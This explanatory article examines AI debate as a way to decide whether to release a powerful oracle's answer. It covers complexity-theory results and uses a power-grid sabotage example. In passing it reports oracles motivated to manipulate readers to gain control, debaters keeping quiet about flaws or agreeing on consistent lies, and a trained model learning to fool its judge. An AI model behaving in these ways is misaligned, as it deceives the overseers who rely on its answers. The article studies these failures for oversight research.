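# Proving an AI's Answer Hazardous and Proving It Safe: The Asymmetry in AI Debate

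## How a debate would decide whether an AI's answer is released

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who supervise them. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a human judge who could not settle it alone decides which of them argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models. Researchers now consider it one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot check directly. Debate could also be used more narrowly, to decide whether to release an answer from a very capable question-answering AI when its operators cannot fully assess that answer. Two AI debaters would argue in front of a human judge over whether releasing it would enable a catastrophe.

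### Oracles and their answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, use the word "oracle" for an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action. An oracle can therefore affect the world only through the people who read its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that groups with opposed values, who would never agree on how an autonomous AI should behave, could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately.

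That definition leaves out the harm that an accurate answer can do. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The risk can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general idea whose details a well-prepared developer can work out. Bostrom adds that a text can shorten an adversary's vast search among possible ways of doing harm by drawing attention to the most potent ones, even if every fact in it was already public.

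An oracle may also try to manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, expect most oracles to have a motive to do this, as a way to gain control over the world. Manipulation comes from the oracle's own goals, so it is a separate worry from hazardous answers, since an oracle with no bad goals could still tell a dangerous truth to someone who asked for it innocently.

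Suppose engineers ask an oracle how to keep a continental power grid stable when a large plant fails without warning, and it returns two hundred pages of control theory, most of it new. A reviewer can follow parts of the answer. But to judge whether releasing it is dangerous, she would have to work out what a hostile engineer could do by combining any part of it with everything already published, which takes more skill than checking whether that part is correct.

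The usual ways of testing an oracle help little here. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking the oracle only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then exhaustively checking a random sample of perhaps a thousand answers. This gives a decent estimate of how trustworthy the oracle is, but only on questions people could answer. The paper also suggests putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, because they are unlikely to tell the same lie. Both tests are designed to catch false answers. If the grid answer is dangerous because it is true, it would pass the sampling test and the other oracles would confirm it.

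### The debate game

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

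"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so at this point the judge would probably side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because she already felt sure before Alice mentioned the passport, which she had forgotten.

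The method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that both agents will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy.

The judge does not need to understand the whole subject. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, compares the agents to expert witnesses before a jury. The research paper gives a harder example, a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and names one lemma as the first mistake. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, simple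 enough that the judge can check its logic without knowing what all of its terms mean. Alice cannot switch to another lemma, because she has committed to where the first error is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they list as an open question whether one agent could slip in a statement with a hidden flaw that the other does not point out.

Making the zero-sum reward less harsh can give debaters a reason to keep quiet about flaws in an answer. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a forum post that treats debate as a check on an oracle's answers, gives an example. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise its chance of winning by 5 per cent but carries a 10 per cent risk of confusing the judge. The debater will speak up if a confused judge means a draw, but it does better to keep quiet if the rules punish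 both debaters for confusing the judge. In a debate over release, the flaw could be that the answer would let someone cause a disaster. Irving and colleagues reject a reward for joint honesty on similar grounds, arguing that nobody has a prior definition of honesty to reward and that two agents with a common interest could agree on a consistent set of lies.

A short debate could settle a question with thousands of relevant considerations, even though it covers only a few of them. Irving and colleagues grant that the reason for a correct answer is the entire tree of arguments, with every point, every reply and every reply to a reply, and that nobody could show a human the whole tree. A debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because each agent wants to win and chooses the best move it has. If Bob had had a better reply than the one about expedited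 passports, he would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on all possible continuations, yet a single game between two strong players is evidence of which opening was better, and a novice can count the score.

Two further conventions keep the debate on a single path. A debater needs to defeat only one of its opponent's points, however many the opponent made. A debater who changes its line of argument concedes. If Alice hears about expedited passports and says "no, Hawaii", she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. How much an observer can infer about the whole tree from one path therefore depends on how well the debaters play, and an observer can infer little about an opening from a game that a weak player lost.

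### Training a model and checking one answer

Irving and colleagues regard alignment as a problem to solve during training, and they propose debate as a training method. Agents debate copies of themselves over many questions and learn from winning and losing. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate. OpenAI describes debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals, and says that guaranteeing the robustness of those goals would take other techniques.

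Recent work on debate mostly concerns the model as a whole, whereas a release decision concerns one output. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model judging its solutions and assigning rewards. When the model trained alone, it learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the trained model's accuracy peaked at about 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6. This modest gain is an average over many problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) separates designing a training process that teaches a model the right function from checking that a trained model computes it.

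Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the strongest earlier protocol guarantees correct results only on average over a distribution of questions. That is enough for training, because debaters who maximise their win rate under it end up honest on all but a small fraction of questions. But the grid oracle's operators have one question, and they cannot tell whether it falls in that fraction. Li and colleagues offer a protocol that guarantees correct results on each individual question, though only for claims that split into parts in a suitably stable way.

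*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might use debate training to argue that a deployed system is safe. The argument is limited to settings where an unacceptable outcome could only result from many bad actions, so it doesn't cover cases where releasing a single answer could be catastrophic. The paper does suggest that later work could apply something like its training methods to candidate actions before the system takes them, which is close to holding a debate before release.

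*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a process structured like a release debate. A critic model looks for safety violations in another model's response, a defender model contests them, and a judge model reads the exchange and assigns a risk score out of ten. These roles would suit a release debate well, but the responses in the paper are probably easier to judge than those a release debate would need to settle, because a careful human could judge most of them without help.

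Those fixed roles also depart from the 2018 rules. When the question is whether to release an answer, the hazard debater argues that release would enable a catastrophe, and the safety debater argues that it would not. Irving and colleagues liked letting their agents choose what to argue for, and even agree, because then no agent earns a reward for fooling the judge. With fixed sides, one debater always defends a falsehood. Earlier experiments accepted this. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) assigned sides to its human debaters, and Irving and colleagues did the same with the agents in their own small image experiment, reasoning that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy. But debaters with fixed sides can't agree with each other, and their agreement might have reassured a judge.

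### What would prove each claim

A misuse route is a sequence of steps by which someone could use the AI's answer to cause a catastrophe. One debater argues for the hazard claim, that at least one misuse route works, and the other argues for the safety claim, that none does. Exactly one of these claims is true of any answer. If a single route leads from the grid answer to a continent-wide blackout lasting months, the safety claim is false, however many other routes fail.

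The claim that an answer is hazardous suits a kind of proof that complexity theorists call a witness, a single object that proves a claim once someone has checked it. A shopper who says that a supermarket is selling out-of-date milk can prove it by showing one carton, since anybody can read the date. A manager who says that no carton is out of date has no single carton that would prove it. He could check every carton in the shop, or he might have a shorter argument, for instance that the shelves were empty until this morning's delivery, but he can't count on having one.

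A debate protocol should be both sound, meaning that false claims lose, and complete, meaning that true claims can win. A ticket gate, for example, is sound if it rejects every forged ticket and complete if it opens for every valid one, even a crumpled one. It needs both properties, because a gate that never opens is sound but useless. Li and colleagues define the two properties by what an honest player can do in a debate where Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Completeness means that if the claim is true, Alice can always win by arguing honestly, whatever Bob tries. Soundness means that if the claim is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol, whatever Alice tries.

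The soundness condition is hard to meet when Alice argues that the answer is safe. Her claim is false exactly when the hazard claim is true, so the debate is sound for her claim only if the hazard debater can win whenever a working misuse route exists. To win, the hazard debater presumably has to find that route.

Computer security has long had this imbalance. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that an observation can show a system to be insecure, but no observation can show an arbitrary system to be secure. A system can go a year without a break-in and still be insecure, which a single successful break-in would prove. Because Herley's claim is about arbitrary systems, it may still be possible to show that a particular system with special features is secure, as with the manager's empty shelves.

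One misuse route proves the hazard claim, but the safety claim covers every possible route. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes the original debate scheme as one in which the judge could treat one debater's inability to refute the other as reliable proof of the other's position. Under that rule, if the hazard debater fails to produce a working route, the judge concludes that none exists. This inference is valid for the debaters in the 2018 complexity theorem, who have unlimited computing power and overlook nothing. A real hazard debater may fail because no route exists or because it didn't find the one that does, and the judge can't tell which. Alternatively, the safety debater could break its claim into smaller claims that the judge can check one at a time. Debate theory assumes that hard claims can be broken down this way, but a claim about every possible route has no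 obvious first part for the judge to check.

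## What the claim "this answer enables catastrophe" says, step by step

Suppose the oracle's answer on running the power grid includes a mathematical model of how failures spread. When a substation (a site where transmission lines meet) goes down, the power it was carrying moves to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. Suppose also that the grid has 100 substations and a saboteur can disable any three at once. There are 161,700 possible sets of three, nearly all of which would cause a local outage at worst. The worry is that the model would let the saboteur find a set that takes down the whole grid.

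One misuse route of this kind has six steps:

1. The model fits the real grid.
2. The saboteur can disable the three chosen substations together.
3. The failure spreads from those three across the grid.
4. The operators cannot stop it in time.
5. The outage lasts long enough to be catastrophic.
6. The saboteur could not have found this set without the answer.

The hazard claim is that every step holds on at least one route, while the safety claim is that every route has a step that fails. The safety debater can defeat a given route by showing that one step fails, and that step can differ from route to route. One set of substations may be too well guarded, and another may be easy to reach but harmless to lose. After defeating the route through one set of three, the debater still has to address the other 161,699 sets of three, unless the failed step was the fit of the model, which all these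 routes share. It also has to address sets of two or four and every other harmful use of the answer.

### Claims of absence inside the hazard claim

The hazard debater can write a misuse route down in a paragraph, but nothing in that paragraph could show that two of the route's six steps are true, because each claims that something does not exist. "The operators cannot stop it" means that no countermeasure works, and "not without the answer" means that no equally good source exists elsewhere.

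The hazard claim has the form ∃r ∀c ∀s H(r, c, s), where r is a route, c is a countermeasure and s is another source. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The judge would check H, which means that the route's other steps hold, the countermeasure fails against it, and the source does not reveal the set. The safety claim is the negation, ∀r ∃c ∃s not-H(r, c, s). For every route, either one of those other steps fails, or some countermeasure works, or some other source reveals the set.

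Irving and colleagues arrange claims of these forms in levels. If a claim has the form "there is an x that passes the check", showing one such x proves it, and the claim belongs to the complexity class NP. If x must also survive every possible reply y, the claim is one level higher, and settling it takes a game of two moves, in which one player names x and the other looks for a y that defeats it. The hazard claim belongs at this higher level. Showing a route to catastrophe is only the first move, and the claim isn't proved until every reply has failed.

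On any single route, then, the safety debater can win with one witness, such as a sequence for disconnecting lines that contains the failure, or a published study that identifies the same three substations. The hazard debater has no comparable witness to show that neither exists.

The replies can continue past two moves. The hazard debater can argue that a countermeasure would work in theory but that nobody in the control room would think of it in the four minutes available. It can also argue that the saboteur would block the countermeasure first, which adds a step to the route and lets the safety debater look for a second countermeasure. Debate theory allows for this, because each extra exchange moves the claim up one more rung and the debate takes another round.

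If the safety debater cannot name a countermeasure, the judge may conclude that there is none. A hazard verdict reached this way rests on the same inference as a safety verdict reached because the hazard debater could not name a route to harm. In both cases the judge takes a failed search as proof of absence. The inference is safer for a hazard verdict, because searching for a way to stop one specified failure is probably much easier than searching two hundred pages for any way to do harm.

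### How a judge could check each step

The six steps call for different kinds of evidence.

| Step | Main way to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits the grid | Records: compare the model's predictions with logs of past disturbances | The grid may never have lost these three substations together |
| The saboteur can disable all three | Expert judgment about the sites | The result depends on who the saboteur is |
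| The failure spreads | Computation: run the model | The run is only as good as the model |
| The operators cannot stop it | Expert judgment, helped by drills | An untried countermeasure might work |
| The outage lasts long enough | Forecast of repairs | Nobody has repaired this damage before |
| The saboteur needed the answer | Search of published sources, then expert judgment | A search can miss a source |

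Debate theory works best for disputes about computation. Irving and colleagues describe how two debaters could settle a dispute over a long simulation that contains no randomness. One debater states the result at the halfway point and at the end. The other says which half contains the mistake, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. If the cascade in the grid model unfolds over 64 time steps, six halvings are enough. The judge only has to understand the rule that takes the grid from one time step to the next, not the whole cascade.

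Records can work nearly as well if the judge can see them. In the 2018 paper, the debaters may reveal small pieces of evidence that is too large for the judge to read in full, but only if they cannot fake those pieces. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The judge could see a log of last year's disturbances if the grid company agreed to hand it over, but nobody can reveal how the operators would respond to an attack that has never happened.

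That leaves much of the route to expert judgment. Whether operators could stop the failure depends on their training, their alarms, how many people are on shift and how quickly they understand the situation, and these factors interact. A debate normally follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine as simply as by addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general. A tired crew and a confusing alarm might cause a disaster only in combination, so a challenge to either one alone could mislead the judge.

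The length of the outage is a forecast, and it may be that nobody knows how long repairs would take. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can also defend the claim that ignorance is justified. In a release debate with fixed sides, the safety debater could use this by arguing that nobody can say whether repairs would take two days or two months. That would be a fair objection to the hazard debater's proof, but it would give the judge no reason to expect repairs to take only two days.

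The forecast also needs a definition of catastrophe, and published ones differ a great deal. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. By August 2026 the company was rewriting these rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. California's law on the most powerful AI models, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a much lower bar of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. A blackout that killed 300 people and did 20 billion dollars of damage would exceed California's thresholds but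 not OpenAI's. The debaters could agree on every fact about such a blackout and still disagree about whether the step holds.

### Chance events

So far each step has been either true or false, but real failures depend partly on luck. An overloaded line may hold or give way, and a repair crew may be five minutes or an hour from the site.

The halving procedure fails when a debater can choose how random events turn out. Irving and colleagues point out that if every step of a simulation includes some randomness, a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. Suppose that when a failure reaches a new substation, that substation has an even chance of failing too. The hazard debater presents a cascade in which twenty substations fail one after another. The chance of this is about one in a million, but halving cannot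 expose the problem because no single step is false. Whichever failure the safety debater questions, the judge will see an event with a probability of one half and find nothing wrong with it. The safety debater can mislead the judge in the same way, by presenting a run in which a dangerous cascade happens to die out.

The judge should not reject a story just because multiplying the probabilities of its steps gives a small number. Any particular run of a random process is unlikely, including the runs that end in the usual way. If a thousand different sequences of failures all lead to a grid-wide blackout, each can be rare while the blackout itself is probable. The judge needs the total probability of all the sequences that end in a blackout, which can't be worked out from one story.

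Irving and colleagues consider several repairs but leave the problem open. An honest debater might find some quantity that behaves implausibly, such as twenty coin flips that all land in the saboteur's favour, though they doubt that one always exists. It might instead present a second run, just as plausible as the first, in which the cascade stops after two substations. This would show that a single run is not enough to decide the question, but a dishonest debater could use the same move against a typical run. The question could also fix the random draws in advance. The simulation would then have only one correct result, but Irving and colleagues expect that real agents could not learn to play this version, especially if small changes in the system have large effects.

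Fixing the random draws looks more promising for the grid model itself. Their worry concerns simulations that may be too long for anyone to run, whereas these debaters could run the grid model on a computer. They could number 1,024 runs, fix the draws for each, and argue about how many end in a blackout. Irving and colleagues describe a similar procedure for counting prime numbers, in which the debaters repeatedly halve the disputed range. After ten halvings, only one disputed run would remain, which the debaters could settle step by step. But this gives only the probability of a blackout in the model, and no comparable simulator exists for the operators, the repair crews or the saboteur.

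The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with the six steps. If each has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the route works about 12 per cent of the time, even though a judge considering each step separately will find it more likely than not. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence. The judge could then multiply the stated probabilities. Irving and colleagues add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that the idea needs experiments.

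The original claims treat a route as either working or failing, but a route might work 12 per cent of the time, which is surely too often for a catastrophe. Both claims therefore need a threshold. The hazard claim becomes "there is a route that works with probability at least p", and the safety claim becomes "every route falls below p". The people who run the debate have to choose p before it starts. If they choose one in a thousand, the safety debater can defeat a route only by showing that one step is nearly impossible, rather than just doubtful, or that the combined doubts about its steps bring its probability below p.

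The hazard debater also chooses its example from 161,700 candidate sets. If the model wrongly marks one harmless set in a thousand as catastrophic, about 160 harmless sets will look catastrophic. The set that the model ranks as the worst may owe its rank to an error in the model, so the judge should trust the model's fit less for that set than for one drawn at random. Running the model again would repeat any such error.

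*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to handle chains of uncertain steps outside a debate. The method breaks an attack into the tactics it requires, and experts estimate each tactic's probability of success and how uncertain they are about it. A computer then draws many random samples from those estimates to produce a range for the overall risk. This keeps an attack from passing as plausible just because each step is. The inputs are still opinions, though, so the judge would have to trust the experts or let the debaters argue over each estimate.

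### What "not without the answer" means

Published definitions differ most on the last step, and some omit it. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard applies whether or not the information is available elsewhere, and the grid example supports his view that public facts can still be hazardous. Anyone with a laptop can list all 161,700 sets in a second, so in that sense they are already public. But the list is useless to a saboteur who doesn't know which set to pick.

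The test used by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) also involves no comparison. FERC protects engineering or design details about energy infrastructure if, among other conditions, they could be "useful to a person planning an attack" and reveal more than a location. *18 CFR § 388.113* (2020) uses nearly the same wording. Whether or not the rule would legally cover an oracle's answer, a working model of how failures spread through an existing grid would be useful to an attacker, and so would most good advice on keeping that grid running. Such a broad test is workable for FERC because, instead of only publishing or withholding protected information, it can share it under a non-disclosure agreement with people whose identity and purpose it has checked. If a debate can end only in release or refusal, the same test would block nearly every useful answer.

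California's law also makes a comparison, but it excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of the same general type. This suits a debate well, because the safety debater can defeat a route by producing a document. If the answer picks out one set, an engineering paper with the same finding would presumably count as similar, but a bare list of all the sets would not. The law might not cover the grid case, however, because a person who reads an answer and then disables three substations does not obviously fit its definition of catastrophic risk. That definition is limited to expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to certain crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and to a model's escape from control.

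OpenAI's 2025 rules include a "net new" condition, which an outcome meets only if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI applies this condition to whole areas of capability, but it could also be applied to a single answer. If the answer lets one person find the set in an afternoon, the safety debater could not then win merely by showing that ten engineers would have found it in a year. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline. A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with every new AI system. If it rose, each release could make the next one look harmless by comparison.

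AI companies and researchers often call this last step "uplift", meaning the ability that access to an AI system adds. One developer's rules, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), set thresholds at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", with a proposal to measure uplift in controlled trials comparing people with and without the model. However, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading organisations' definitions of uplift contradict one another. RAND, a research institute, counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word for how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means one model's improvement over an earlier one, not over what a person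 could do without a model. The paper also notes that many thresholds leave it unclear whether the people in the comparison may already use AI.

Even with an agreed formula, the result depends on which saboteur one imagines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines efficacy uplift as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the expected probability without it. Suppose the grid answer gives any saboteur a 12 per cent chance of success. A trained engineer with a 6 per cent chance using public maps alone gets an uplift of 2, while a novice whose chance was one in ten thousand gets an uplift of 1,200. Both figures describe the same answer and the same route, and each debater would have a reason to prefer one of them. The debaters therefore need to know which saboteur the claim is about before they argue over whether he needed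 the answer.

A trial could then give the judge some evidence. Suppose fifty engineers without the answer spend a week looking for a catastrophic set of three and none of them finds one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that result is still compatible with a success rate of nearly 6 per cent among engineers like them. A real saboteur could also search for a year instead of a week.

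## Why the two claims are equally provable when debaters have unlimited computing power

Fifty engineers can search for a week and miss a set of substations that a patient saboteur would find in a year. In the oldest theorem about AI debate, Irving and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and so never overlook anything. They then worked out which questions a much weaker judge could settle by watching the debaters argue. Under their assumption, the safety claim is as easy to prove as the hazard claim.

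### Turning "there is" and "for all" into moves

In the theorem, a computer program called H replaces the human judge. H reads the question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs true or false. It runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Complexity theorists treat this as a rough definition of practical computation.

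Without debaters, H can settle only questions in the class P. One move by one debater lets H settle questions of the form "is there a move that H would accept as proof?", which form the class NP.

An opponent's reply adds a "for all", meaning the first move must survive every possible reply. Nobody has to check them all, because a perfect opponent picks the most damaging reply, and a first move that survives that one would survive the others too.

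| Moves | Form of the claim | Class | A question of this form about the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Does losing substations 34, 61 and 88 black out the model grid? |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Does losing any set of three black it out? |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Is there a set whose loss no countermeasure can contain? |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Can the saboteur win a long contest in which he and the operators take turns? |

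PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the question's length, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go is an example if the rules limit the number of turns. The idea of treating such problems as contests is much older than AI debate. Li and colleagues trace it to a 1981 paper by Chandra and others on alternating Turing machines, theoretical computers whose steps switch between "some choice leads to yes" and "every choice leads to yes".

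### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which debate gives the right answer if both debaters play optimally and can make polynomially many moves. The proof is short because it relies on a textbook result that any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a series of alternating "there is" and "for all" quantifiers, followed by a polynomial-time check. The debaters take turns choosing values for the quantifiers, one per move.

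Most of the proof consists of the textbook result, which uses the same halving trick that settled the dispute over the 64 steps of the grid model. Suppose a computer has 100 bits of memory, which can form about 10³⁰ different patterns. A computer that returns to an earlier pattern will loop forever, so any computation that finishes does so within about 10³⁰ steps. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes", and she and Bob keep halving it as before. Each round adds one "there is" (a midpoint) and one "for all" (both halves must be right). After about a hundred rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check.

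Debate in this form cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup*, a 2020 account of debate research at OpenAI, that anyone could work out who wins a debate by trying every line of play in turn and backtracking. This might take an enormous amount of time, but it needs only enough memory for one transcript, which can't be longer than the judge can read.

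### Swapping the two sides

PSPACE is closed under complement, which means that if a problem belongs to it, so does the same problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged. A computer that decides whether an answer is hazardous can also decide whether it is safe by reversing its output at the last step, which takes almost no extra memory. A debate that can settle the hazard claim can therefore settle the safety claim.

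Nobody has shown that NP is closed under complement, and most complexity theorists think it isn't. But NP models a debater with no opponent. In that setting, a shopper can prove that a store has out-of-date milk by holding up one carton, while the manager has nothing comparable to show when all the milk is fresh. With an opponent, the manager can challenge them to find an out-of-date carton, and if an opponent who searches perfectly finds none, he has proved his claim.

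The same is true of the full claims about the grid, which include countermeasures and other sources. The hazard claim and its negation describe a single game, in which the hazard debater names a route and the safety debater replies. In a game with a fixed number of moves, no hidden information and no draws, one player can always force a win. The answer is hazardous if that player is the hazard debater and safe if it is the safety debater, even though in the second case nobody has produced anything that could count as a witness for safety.

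When the number of moves is small and fixed, it still matters who speaks first, because the debater arguing against a claim that begins with "for every" has to open. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* avoids this by considering only problems that can be written with either debater moving first. When the number of moves can grow with the question, one extra opening move makes no difference.

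In some cases the safety debater would not need an opponent. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, cite a 1992 theorem that a single all-powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE by answering the judge's questions. That includes claims that something does not exist. However, the method requires a precise mathematical definition of what counts as a working route. The theorem is false in general when the check involves consulting a black box, such as a human's opinion about whether a tired crew would notice an alarm. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors conclude that the provers then have to compete. *How to Avoid Debate* nevertheless returns to single provers, because debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and this may not be realistic.

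### Counting primes and counting substations

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a counting problem. Alice claims an exact count of the primes up to some large number and says how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong, and Bob identifies one that is. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

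Barnes and colleagues give a small example. A dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. However she splits the 9 between two ranges, at least one count will be wrong. Suppose she says that 5 are no greater than 10 and 4 lie between 11 and 20. The second count is correct, so her opponent disputes the first. She now says that 3 are no greater than 5 and 2 lie between 6 and 10. The second count is too high by one, because 7 is the only prime between 6 and 10. Whatever she says next, she will eventually have to claim that 6, 8, 9 or 10 is prime, which the judge can refute by division.

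The debate stays short even when the range is very large. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, it takes about 100 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. Alice, however, needs the exact count of primes in the range, and the best known method of computing it would take around 10¹⁵ steps.

The protocol can be applied to the grid if the model involves no chance and a "working" set is one whose loss blacks out the whole model grid. The safety debater claims that none of the 161,700 sets works. If the debaters number the substations from 1 to 100, they can first separate the 79,540 sets that include at least one of substations 1 to 20 from the 82,160 that include none of them. The safety debater's claim already covers both parts, so it has nothing to add. Suppose the hazard debater knows that losing substations 34, 61 and 88 blacks out the grid.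 It chooses the second part, which contains that set, and they divide that part in turn. After 18 halvings one set is left, because 18 doublings give 262,144, more than 161,700. The judge runs the model on that set, and if the grid blacks out, the hazard debater wins. If no working set exists, every sequence of choices leads to a harmless set, and the hazard debater loses whatever it chooses.

When the safety debater claims that exactly zero sets work, the halving is not really needed. Eighteen choices between two halves are just enough to identify one set, so the hazard debater has gradually named a witness, and it could have said "34, 61 and 88" in its first move. Halving is more useful when both debaters agree that some sets work. If the hazard debater says that 3,000 do, too many to guard, and the safety debater says 300, neither can prove its figure by naming one set, but halving will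 still lead them to a single set that they disagree about.

Irving and colleagues point out that halving also requires describing the parts in a way the judge can follow. Numbered substations make this easy. Dividing all the possible misuses of two hundred pages into two halves, or counting either half, seems much harder. If the safety debater claims that there are no routes to misuse, the hazard debater can avoid this problem by naming one directly.

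### Questioning copies of a debater

The prime-counting example has a loophole. Suppose the dishonest debater says there are 2 primes "between 5 and 10" without saying whether that includes 5. If it does, the count is right, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but she has counted 5 twice, so adding her two halves gives the wrong total. If it doesn't, the count is wrong. She wants to wait for the objection and then choose the meaning that defeats it.

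Barnes and colleagues saw the same trick in debates between people about physics puzzles, where "the displacement of the iceberg" could include or exclude the air trapped in the ice. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater can question copies of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copies cannot communicate with each other and do not know what happened afterwards. If they all define the ambiguous term the same way, the opponent is committed to that definition, and the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument it makes false. If their definitions differ, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

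Cross-examination also lets a debate cover computations too large to describe to the judge. Suppose the grid model tracks a million readings at each step. The halving protocol requires Alice to state all of them at the midpoint, but the judge could never read that many, so she gives a summary such as "the northern lines are strained but holding". Many exact states fit this description. Some may follow from the start of the run and others may lead to the result she claims, even if none does both, so Bob cannot tell which half to dispute. With cross-examination, he can ask an early copy of Alice for the load on line 417 at step 32, or for any other single reading, so Alice is in effect committed to a complete record. Once the dispute narrows to one step, only a few readings matter, and Bob can quote the copy's answers if Alice changes them.

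Barnes and colleagues report that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The two claims should remain equally provable as long as the honest debater can win from either side. But the result requires the debaters to be copies of each other, so that Bob can predict how Alice's copies will reply. Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game may have no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater has to agree with its own copies while staying unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. This would be a problem for any guarantee about optimal play. Some newer protocols, designed for debaters with limited computing power, drop direct counterarguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists restoring them, along with cross-examination, as an open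 problem.

### How little the judge has to read

A human judge also has limited time, and the 2018 theorem lets the amount she must read grow with the length of the question. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, in the question and transcript together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

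In their method, one debater writes out the whole calculation that leads to the verdict as a circuit of simple logic gates, including the value of every gate. The other debater points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. They call this cross-examination too, although nobody questions a copy. The judge reads that gate's location, which takes as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, plus three bits for the gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of a billion gates, the judge reads about 33 bits.

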